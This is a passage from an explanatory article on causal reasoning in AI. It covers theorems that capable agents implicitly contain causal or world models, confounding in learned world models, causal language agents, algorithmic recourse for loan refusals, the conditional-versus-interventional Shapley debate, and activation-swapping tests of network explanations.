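The full proof applies this idea to any number of variables. It starts with the variables that directly determine the payoff and works back through their causes, one link at a time. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The method can miss weak arrows but does not add false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can calculate good decisions under all these changes, so the model and the ability to adapt are equivalent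 in terms of information.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers "almost all" environments that meet these conditions:

- **The decision does not affect the things that determine its payoff.** The painkiller changes neither the infection nor the inflammation. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but driving a car does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof.
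- **The best decision depends on the circumstances.** If the painkiller had no side effects, a doctor could give it to everyone and reveal nothing.
- **The agent knows what has changed.** This makes the theorem stronger, since coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard.
- **The agent has low regret under every local intervention and every mixture of them.** A local intervention changes a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or turning every "yes" into a "no". The set has to cover all the relevant variables, including those the agent cannot see.

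The exceptions to "almost all" take up zero volume, as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. In one exception, a variable affects the spread of another but not its average, and the payoff depends only on the average, so changing the first variable never alters the best decision. The outsider also needs to know which variables exist and what each outcome is worth.

The agent makes only one kind of decision, such as whether to use a painkiller, and never reports any predictions. Yet its decisions reveal how variables that nobody has observed affect one another, which is more than one would expect to learn from them. This is a reply to the objection that the argument is close to circular because an agent that does well under every intervention obviously knows a lot about interventions.

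Passive records often leave the direction of cause and effect open. The theorem therefore also implies that a system trained only on such records can't guarantee low regret under all these changes, unless its designers have built in assumptions that settle that direction. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions.

A test of the recovery method used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when the agent was allowed a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent was simulated by a program that calculated the best decision and chose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. The test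 therefore shows that the method tolerates mistakes, but it did not involve a trained AI system.

### Agents with many goals

The first theorem does not cover agents whose actions change the world, such as robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such agents need no internal model, because the world is its own best model and they can keep looking at it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent must have an internal model if it reliably achieves a wide range of goals with many steps.

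Each environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal consists of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

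Consider a robot pushing a door that sometimes sticks. It can meet its goal in either of two ways: press the left button, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times, or press the right button, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times. If the door opens on half of all pushes, the right button is more likely to succeed for every k up to 49, and the left button is more likely to succeed from 50 upwards. We can therefore estimate how often the door opens from the value of k at which the robot switches buttons.

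Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 reveals this. With k = 47, the right button succeeds about 69% of the time and the left about 31%. The guarantee requires a success rate of at least half of 69%, or about 35%, so the robot can't press the left button. It must choose correctly for every k except 48 to 51.

The theorem turns this into a bound on the error in the probability P of any transition:

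|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here P̂ is the estimate of P that one can extract from the agent's choices. For P = 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.5, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 100 × 0.5 = 50, so the error is at most √0.01 = 0.1. With a depth of 10,001, it is at most 0.01. An agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore still have an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays under some fixed limit below 100%.

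The bound is looser relative to P when the event is rare. If P is 0.01, the same depth and failure rate allow an error of about 0.02, so the agent's model could assign the event a probability of zero and still satisfy the bound.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If a robot cares only about whether the door is open after its next action, it should push whenever pushing works more often than any other action, whether that is 10% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive any bounds on the probabilities from the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind. Only longer-term goals force an agent to compare how often something will happen with a threshold.

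They also ran an experiment with trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Even so, the extracted model was accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

### New goals and new environments

The two theorems concern different abilities. An agent that handles new goals needs to know what its own actions will do, and one that handles new environments also needs to know how the parts of the environment affect one another.

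Suppose that when a robot presses a button, a motor and a warning light usually come on in the same step. If the robot knows the probability of each combination, it can plan for any goal involving the motor and the light without knowing whether the motor powers the light or a signal from the light starts the motor. But it does need to know this if an engineer disconnects the light, because the motor will still run only if it doesn't depend on the light's signal. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next generally do not determine the direction of cause and effect between things that change together.

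According to the theorems, whether a capable agent needs a causal model depends on its goals and environment. To pursue many long goals in a stable environment, an agent needs a model of its own interventions. It needs a full causal graph only when other things may intervene too.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the first kind of knowledge more precise. If choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, the extracted probabilities describe the effects of interventions. Like the results of the hospital trial, these probabilities don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions, unless the result of every action is certain.

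### Weaker assumptions

Nayebi also proves what he calls selection theorems, which require less of the agent. Its regret has to be low only on average over a set of either-or goals like those about the door, and it may choose at random between buttons. With one convenient setting of a constant in the proof, and leaving out a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

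2/√n + 1.33 × (average regret)

For n = 10,000 and an average regret of 3%, this gives 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, whereas in the 2025 theorem the whole error goes to zero as goals get longer. The second term remains because the assumption here is weaker, and an agent with low average regret may still know nothing about a few transitions.

Nayebi then drops the requirement that the agent observe everything. Different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations, so one can no longer expect to recover the mechanism, but the agent must have memory. Suppose two corridors look the same, but one leads to a locked door and the other to an open one. An agent with low regret on bets about the doors has to remember which way it came. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the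 2025 result to agents that don't observe everything. Analyses by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues (both 2026) stay closer to the 2025 result, and Nayebi classes them as work on recovering models explicitly where the agent observes everything.

### Does the agent use the model?

All these theorems are about what an outsider could calculate from an agent's behaviour. They do not show that the agent contains or consults anything like a causal graph. Someone could work out the distances between stations from a railway timetable and the trains' speeds, although the timetable lists no distances. Similarly, a table of the best decision for every situation would satisfy the 2024 theorem without containing a causal graph. Richens and colleagues concede that their result establishes a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use". The method also recovers how the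 environment really works, which may differ from any model the agent relies on.

This is a strong objection to reading the theorems as claims about how AI systems think, but it matters less for what the systems have to learn. However an agent stores the information, and whatever its architecture, it must have got the information from its training or its design. Richens and colleagues also conclude that in a domain where nobody can learn the underlying dynamics, no agent can guarantee success at long tasks without learning more as it goes.

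A real system is also unlikely to meet the conditions with a lookup table, because there are far too many situations to store one by one. Finding out what a network does use requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found a description of the board in the network's internal numbers. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. The network was therefore using a representation of the board's state, though that is less than a model of how moves change the board.

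The other main objection is that real agents never face most of the changes the 2024 theorem requires. A doctor may move between a few wards but does not have to cope with every possible intervention on every bodily process. The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks were mild enough that models using every available association did best. Richens and Everitt accept that agents which face fewer changes need less causal knowledge. Nayebi makes the more general point that no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

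Low regret is also a demanding standard. GPT-6 Astra almost never repaired greenhouses with two separate faults, so neither worst-case theorem would guarantee that it has an accurate model of those greenhouses. The theorems show what a very robust agent would have to know. They imply little about an agent that is useful most of the time but fails when something unusual changes, which fairly describes most current systems.

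### When a world model captures the effect of an action

If a very capable agent has to know the effects of its actions anyway, developers might do better to train a model of those effects directly. Such a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) sets out when this prediction equals P(next state | state, do(action)). As in the adjustment formula, there must be no hidden confounder of action and outcome, and every action must sometimes occur in every relevant state (overlap). The first requirement holds if the agent chooses its actions at random or using only information that the model also has.

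Recordings of other people often fail the test. Suppose a model learns from dashboard cameras that cannot pick up ice on the road. The drivers feel the ice and slow down. Imagine that a fifth of trips are icy, that drivers go slowly on 90% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones, and that the chances of a crash are as follows:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 4% | 10% |
| Dry road | 0.5% | 1% |
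| All recorded trips | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| If every driver did this | 1.2% | 2.8% |

Ice is a confounder here, like severity in the hospital example. Driving slowly is safer on both icy and ice-free roads, but slow trips have the higher crash rate because more of them are on ice, so a planner that relied on the model would speed up.

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that more passive data does not eliminate this kind of error, and show that the error can grow as it passes from one part of a system to the next. In their simulation, strengthening a hidden confounder raised the squared error of a model trained on passive sequences from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at about 0.040. The causal model's advantage shrank when the observed action was a better indicator of the hidden confounder.

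### Building the graph in

An ordinary world model can learn the effects of actions without a causal graph if the actions are random and the model has data on everything relevant. A graph might still help it learn from less data or predict the effects of untried combinations of actions. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested this in seven simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables.

The training data came from a run of 10,000 steps. At about half of them, the simulator set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. A planner then chose among six actions. It used a learned model to simulate each one for three steps, rejected any it expected to push a certain variable past a safety limit, and did nothing if none remained. The causal model had a separate mechanism for each variable and learned which variables affected which, while the other models learned a single mechanism for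 the whole system.

The scores below measure unsafe choices. A score of 0 matches a planner with the true equations, and 1 matches a planner that assumes its actions have no effect.

| | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set at once | 20 variables, one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model over the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
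| Causal model over variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The causal model's advantage in the first column is within the noise. It is much clearer in the second column, which shows the planners' results on combinations that never occurred in training, as one would expect if separate mechanisms are easier to recombine. The causal model also had the lower prediction error in all 396 paired comparisons and recovered every 10-variable graph exactly.

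In the bottom row, an unsuitable causal model did worse than no causal model. This model applied an instruction such as "set variable 3" to the third of its own internal variables, but nothing in its training made that variable correspond to the third real one. This is the same problem as with the two mixtures of size and brightness, but here it has consequences for safety.

Telling the ordinary models which variables an action sets removed a good part of their disadvantage, and the results in the table's middle row include this help. Replacing the causal model's explicit do-operator with one it had to learn made almost no difference (0.25 against 0.26). The causal model's advantage seems to come from applying the action to the right variable and giving each variable its own mechanism.

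Madapathi's simulated systems have the same form as the causal model, which gives that model an advantage. An earlier version of the paper claimed a 36-fold improvement in safety, but Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The causal model behind it had learned a graph with no arrows, and the task mostly tested whether models could handle larger values than they had seen in training. When Madapathi moved those values into the training range, the rival model's rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

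### Language agents with causal graphs

Song and Cai tested causal models on language agents that use several tools or skills. Their system, CausalCompose, records what happens after each action and builds a graph from the effects that recur in the same direction and after the same delay. When the language model proposes an action, the system checks the action's prerequisites, predicts its effects, and sends it back for revision if there is a conflict. Once an action has been taken, the system compares the result with the prediction.

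They used 134 household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline (τ-bench). The share of tasks completed was:

| | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| World model trained on sequences | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| True causal graph | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
| CausalCompose | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

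CausalCompose came first on all three. On the household tasks, however, an agent with the true graph did barely better than one with no world model, so other parts of CausalCompose must account for much of its lead there. Checking prerequisites and comparing results with predictions could help an agent even if its graph were poor. In a separate comparison on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true graph from 45% to 75%.

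With 134 tasks, the eight-point lead over having no world model could also easily be due to chance, and Song and Cai themselves treat results without confidence intervals as diagnostic. Their guarantee for the discovered graph is that it includes the true arrows, not that it excludes false ones. The results are encouraging for tool use, where one step is often a prerequisite for another, but they do not isolate the value of the causal graph.

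Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, report a much bigger gap, but it is weaker evidence. Their agents won 79% of their games, while language models won 11%. The agents had trained inside a simulator of the game and the language models played from a written description, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the model's form.

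### LeCun's programme and video world models

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, has made world models the centre of his research. He defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026), which means predicting the effects of interventions. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, describes world models as learning "the statistical structure of space and time", which could mean association alone. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term covers everything from models of how a system changes to learned simulators and models that generate future observations and actions together.

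A model that only continues a video predicts what usually comes next in similar recordings. It may show a glass shattering after it falls, but it has no input for the choice to catch it. Interactive models take such choices as input. The start-up Overworld, for instance, builds game scenes that adapt as the player's character moves. Game players mostly react to what is on the screen, which the model also receives as input. Hidden confounding should therefore be a smaller problem than in footage of real drivers, who also react to things they hear, feel and remember that the camera does not record. Alaswad and colleagues caution that adding an action as an input does not make a model causally correct if its training data are passive.

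LeCun's approach favours predicting an abstract description of the next state over generating every pixel. Kori and Russo point out that even the versions with mathematical guarantees about the learned description do not specify causal variables, mechanisms or the targets of interventions. The 2025 theorem implies that this omission need not stop an agent from pursuing many goals in a stable environment, provided it has learned the effects of its own actions. The omission would matter more for a household robot whose owner rewires the lights. The robot might have learned to predict the effects of its own actions perfectly under the old wiring and still be unable to predict what the new wiring will do.

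To test for this difference, researchers could train a robot in a room until it handles new goals well, then change one mechanism and tell the robot exactly what changed. A robot with only a model of its own actions should need more practice wherever the change has indirect effects, while one with the right causal graph should adapt immediately. Richens and colleagues' extraction method needs only the agent's choices, so researchers could also use it on commercial systems whose internal workings are secret. Comparing the extracted probabilities before and after the change would show which effects the agent had worked out and which it had missed.

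## What causal models add to explanation

Extracting a model from a robot's choices shows what the robot must know, but not why it made a particular choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises the philosopher James Woodward's influential account of explanation. On this account, explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it, so that one can tell what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, control the result.

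By this standard, an accurate prediction may explain nothing. The river gauge predicts the water level very well, but changing its reading would not change the water level, so the reading cannot explain why the river is high.

One also has to decide whether to explain the world or a program's output. In the case of the network that detected pneumonia partly from a metal token in the X-ray, erasing the token from the image could change the output, so the token helps explain the output but not why the patient is ill. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, therefore distinguish a person's real features from the program's numerical inputs. Those inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations among the real features.

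### Three explanations of one refusal

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender whose program approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, which gives a total of 75,000 + 125,000 = $200,000, so the program refuses. Here are three ways to explain the refusal:

| | Explanation |
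|---|---|
| Rule trace | Approval requires a total of $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. |
| Feature score | Compared with the average applicant, salary lowers the total by $25,000 and savings lower it by another $25,000. |
| Causal explanation | If the applicant had earned $10,000 more, they would also have saved $3,000 more, and the program would have approved the loan. |

The rule trace is the kind of answer MYCIN gave when a doctor typed WHY. It records completely and exactly what the program did, but not where the savings came from.

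The feature score divides the gap between this applicant's total and the average total between salary and savings. The program calculates the total by multiplying savings by five and adding salary. In Karimi and colleagues' simulated population, the average salary is $100,000 and average savings are $30,000, so the average total is $250,000. This applicant's salary is $25,000 below average. Their savings are $5,000 below average, which lowers the total by another $25,000. Each feature therefore accounts for half of the $50,000 gap, which might suggest that the applicant could work on either one separately.

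People in this population save 30% of any extra salary. The causal explanation uses this fact, but the program does not contain it.

### Advice that allows for side effects

A popular way to explain a refusal is to find the most similar set of features that the program would have approved. Researchers call this a nearest counterfactual explanation:

minimise distance(x, applicant's features), where the program approves x

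The loan applicant would need to raise either their salary from $75,000 to $100,000 or their savings from $25,000 to $30,000. Both calculations assume that changing one does not affect the other.

Karimi and colleagues point out that this describes where the applicant needs to be, not how to get there. They study algorithmic recourse, which means actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision, and pose a different problem:

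minimise cost(A), where the program approves the applicant after action A has had all its effects

To solve it, they compute a counterfactual with the equation savings := 0.3 × salary + U. The applicant's figures give U = 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, so a $10,000 raise closes the $25,000 gap. The raise brings salary to $85,000, savings to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total to 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000. By their measure, which divides each change by the feature's usual range, this takes about half as much effort as saving an extra $5,000 directly.

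Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. Suppose a program that predicts rice yields suggests moving a paddy 100 metres uphill. The air there is about 1°C colder, which might cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the recommended changes is guaranteed to produce the intended combination of feature values only if the changed features do not affect any others.

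They also tried both approaches on German credit records. The program classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938 as risky. The nearest counterfactual would have required him to wait until he was 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 rejected people, the non-causal advice took 39% more effort on average with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the fitted equations being correct, since nobody tested the advice in practice.

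### When nobody knows the equations

The loan advice depends on people saving 30% of any extra salary. If they saved only 10%, a $10,000 raise would bring the applicant's savings to $26,000 and the total to $215,000, and the program would refuse the loan again. The advice has no margin for error because it recommends the smallest raise that would reach the threshold.

More data can improve an estimate of the average savings rate but may not settle what would happen to one person, just as the hospital trial could not show whether the treatment harmed anyone. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a recommended action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will achieve recourse without knowing the true equations, however much data they have.

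Karimi and colleagues measured the damage in simulations, where they knew the true equations and could check whether the advice worked. They gave each method the correct causal graph but made it estimate the equations:

| How the method handled the equations | Three variables, nonlinear | Seven-variable loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted straight lines | 54% | 19% |
| Averaged over many possible curves | 100% | 100% |
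| Used average effects among similar people | 98% | 94% |

The figures are the percentage of people for whom the advice worked. The loan column is for a linear classifier. With a random forest, the straight-line advice worked for 94%, so its failure rate can vary a lot with the classifier. The two cautious methods succeed by leaving a margin, which makes their advice more demanding. They still need the correct causal graph and assume no hidden confounders.

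This weakens the case for individual advice more than the case for causal models in general. Advice that ignores causes also depends on an equation for savings, one in which salary has no effect on savings.

### Conditioning on a feature or setting it

Many feature scores are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. To score the features of one case, reveal them one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders:

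score of feature i = average over orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected output given S. The dispute is over how to fill in the hidden features. One can condition on S, using the known features as evidence about the hidden ones, or set the inputs in S, written do(S), and draw the rest from their usual distribution as if S were unknown.

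Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two features that always agree. To make their example concrete, suppose that half of all applicants have a job, and that everyone with a job gets payslips while nobody else does. A program outputs 1 for applicants with a job and 0 for the rest, and ignores the entry for payslips. The average output is 0.5. For an applicant with a job, the scores have to divide the remaining 0.5:

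| | Conditioning: job | Conditioning: payslips | Setting: job | Setting: payslips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job revealed first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payslips revealed first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Score (average)** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who learns that the applicant gets payslips can infer that they have a job, so the expected output rises to 1. But if a clerk types "yes" in the payslip field and fills in the job field at random, the expected output stays at 0.5. Conditioning therefore gives half the credit to the payslip field, which the program never uses.

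Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a feature's score should measure its effect on the program's output. SHAP, a widely used software package, had justified its scores by conditioning but calculated them without conditioning, as an approximation. They argue that the approximation was the right quantity, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional scores would make it worse.

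Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Setting features separately creates cases that never occur, such as an applicant with payslips but no job, and can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated features. This is a serious objection for a neural network, because its training doesn't determine how it should respond to such cases. The feature scores for a real applicant could then depend on the network's erratic outputs for impossible ones.

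Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Using real loan records, they ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score, then replaced the top-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the scores from setting features. However, the test favours those scores almost by design, because they measure nearly the same thing, the change in output when an input is replaced. The test also assumes that each feature can be changed without affecting the others, the same assumption that led to poor advice for the loan applicant.

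Their other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by score. Here conditioning found more of the 40, because it also gives some credit to genes correlated with the one the model picked, and one of those may be the true cause.

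Conditioning can also reveal that a program relies indirectly on a feature its designers left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index. Conditioning still gave body mass index a score, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size. The same check could show that a lending program is using other features as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that examining the correlations directly could also reveal this.

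Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for explaining a program's output in Woodward's sense, since changing an unused input makes no difference to the output. Conditional scores measure information instead. They can help researchers choose which genes to test, but the experiment is still necessary.

### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Scores of either kind can mislead people who read them as facts about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, with a glucose reading of

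G := 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes here. But suppose the reading is 130. If C was 20, the probability of diabetes is about 99%. If C was 100, it is below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains the high reading, just as the earthquake explained Mr Holmes's alarm.

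An accurate predictor should therefore use C, and ordinary Shapley values correctly show that a larger breakfast lowers its estimate. A doctor looking for causes might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The doctor cannot rule this out from the data alone, because some features with negative scores do prevent disease.

Martin and Haufe propose setting the other features from outside while observing the one being scored. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 130, the reading is no longer evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so C gets a score of zero. This removes the false association, but calculating the score requires knowing the causal graph. The new score also doesn't describe how the predictor works, because the predictor does use C. A doctor checking the predictor and a scientist looking for causes therefore need different scores.

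### Swapping activations inside a network

Input scores treat the program as a closed box. With a neural network, researchers can also intervene on the intermediate steps. They know every equation and can set any internal number, which is far more control than a biologist has over a cell, but they lack a description of the network that is short enough to understand.

A common technique is activation swapping, also called an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some of the internal numbers (activations) from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the copied numbers represent a certain fact about the input, the output should change as though only that fact had changed.

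Causal abstraction extends this to a whole algorithm. An algorithm H describes a network L if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a matching translation ω for interventions, such that

τ(result of L after intervention i) = result of H after intervention ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. The algorithm has to match the network's behavior under intervention as well as its ordinary outputs.

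Geiger and colleagues discuss an experiment based on a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Two circles and two stars should get a "yes", and so should a circle with a square and a star with a moon. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), and answers "yes" if they are equal.

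To test whether a trained network works this way, one can swap activations between those two examples:

| | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: two circles, two stars | match | match | yes |
| Second run: circle and square, star and moon | no match | no match | yes |
| First run with B₁ copied from the second | no match | match | **no** |

The network would answer "yes" to each example alone. If copying the activations for B₁ makes it answer "no", it must be combining two separate comparisons. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

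The researchers could not find B₁ and B₂ in separate groups of neurons, but found them after rotating the axes of a layer, so that each new number was a weighted sum of the old ones. The same operation separated size and brightness from their mixtures. A program learned the rotation by adjusting it until the swaps produced the predicted answers.

### Can any algorithm describe any network?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated this experiment with a small network that was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the match to the two-comparison algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With complicated nonlinear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the worse match with rotations may not show where the network stops keeping the comparisons separate. Even an untrained network with random weights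 reached a match of more than 80%.

They then proved that, under certain conditions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some translation makes the algorithm fit the network. The main conditions are that the network is large enough, that no layer loses information about the input, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible answer. If a layer retains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute whether the first pair matches and set the activations to produce the required answer. The translation then performs the computation that people attribute to the network.

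Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other by naming the recipient. A nonlinear translation perfectly matched models with random weights to a simple algorithm for this task. It could also match the two smallest trained models to the algorithm, although neither had learned the task.

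One reply is to allow only linear translations such as rotations, which are too simple to perform much of the computation themselves. On the sentence task, the linear match improved during training roughly as the model did, which is encouraging. But this rule assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found small networks that do not. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these may add something the model lacks.

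In a different reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm for which a suitable translation exists, but deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to cover untested cases too. If a child really compares the two pairs, the same algorithm should predict the child's answers when arrows replace the faces and shapes. A translation contrived to fit one set of examples is unlikely to work on new ones.

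Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their translations worked on new sentences if the names had appeared in the data used to fit the translation, but failed on names that had not. Sutter and colleagues agree that an explanation should generalise. The objection therefore shows that high swap accuracy is not enough by itself, but causal abstraction remains useful as a source of predictions that can turn out wrong.

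### How to tell whether an explanation is right

To test an explanation of a network, researchers should fix the algorithm and the translation first, then apply them to kinds of input that were not used to choose them. They should run the same procedure on a network with random weights, since any success there comes from the translation. They should also include swaps for which rival algorithms predict different results. For example, a network might compute only B₁ as a separate step and handle the second pair and the final comparison together. Swapping B₁ cannot distinguish this network from one that uses the two-comparison algorithm, but swapping B₂ might.

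Claims about the world need to be tested by experiment. Researchers could check the breakfast score by assigning breakfasts at random and comparing the share of people with diabetes in each group. They could check the savings equation by following people whose salaries rose for reasons unrelated to their finances, such as a new national pay scale. If savings rose by much less than 30 cents per dollar, the lender should stop giving advice based on that figure.

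A lender can check its advice about an applicant's next application because that advice is a forecast, whereas nobody can check directly whether a higher salary would have got the applicant the loan last year. Karimi and colleagues suggest using the average effect among similar people when the noise includes circumstances that may change before someone applies again. A lender could record how many applicants followed its advice and how many of them it then approved. If it promised approval to all of them and approved only half, its explanations were wrong about what applicants needed to change, even if each explanation described the program's rule exactly.
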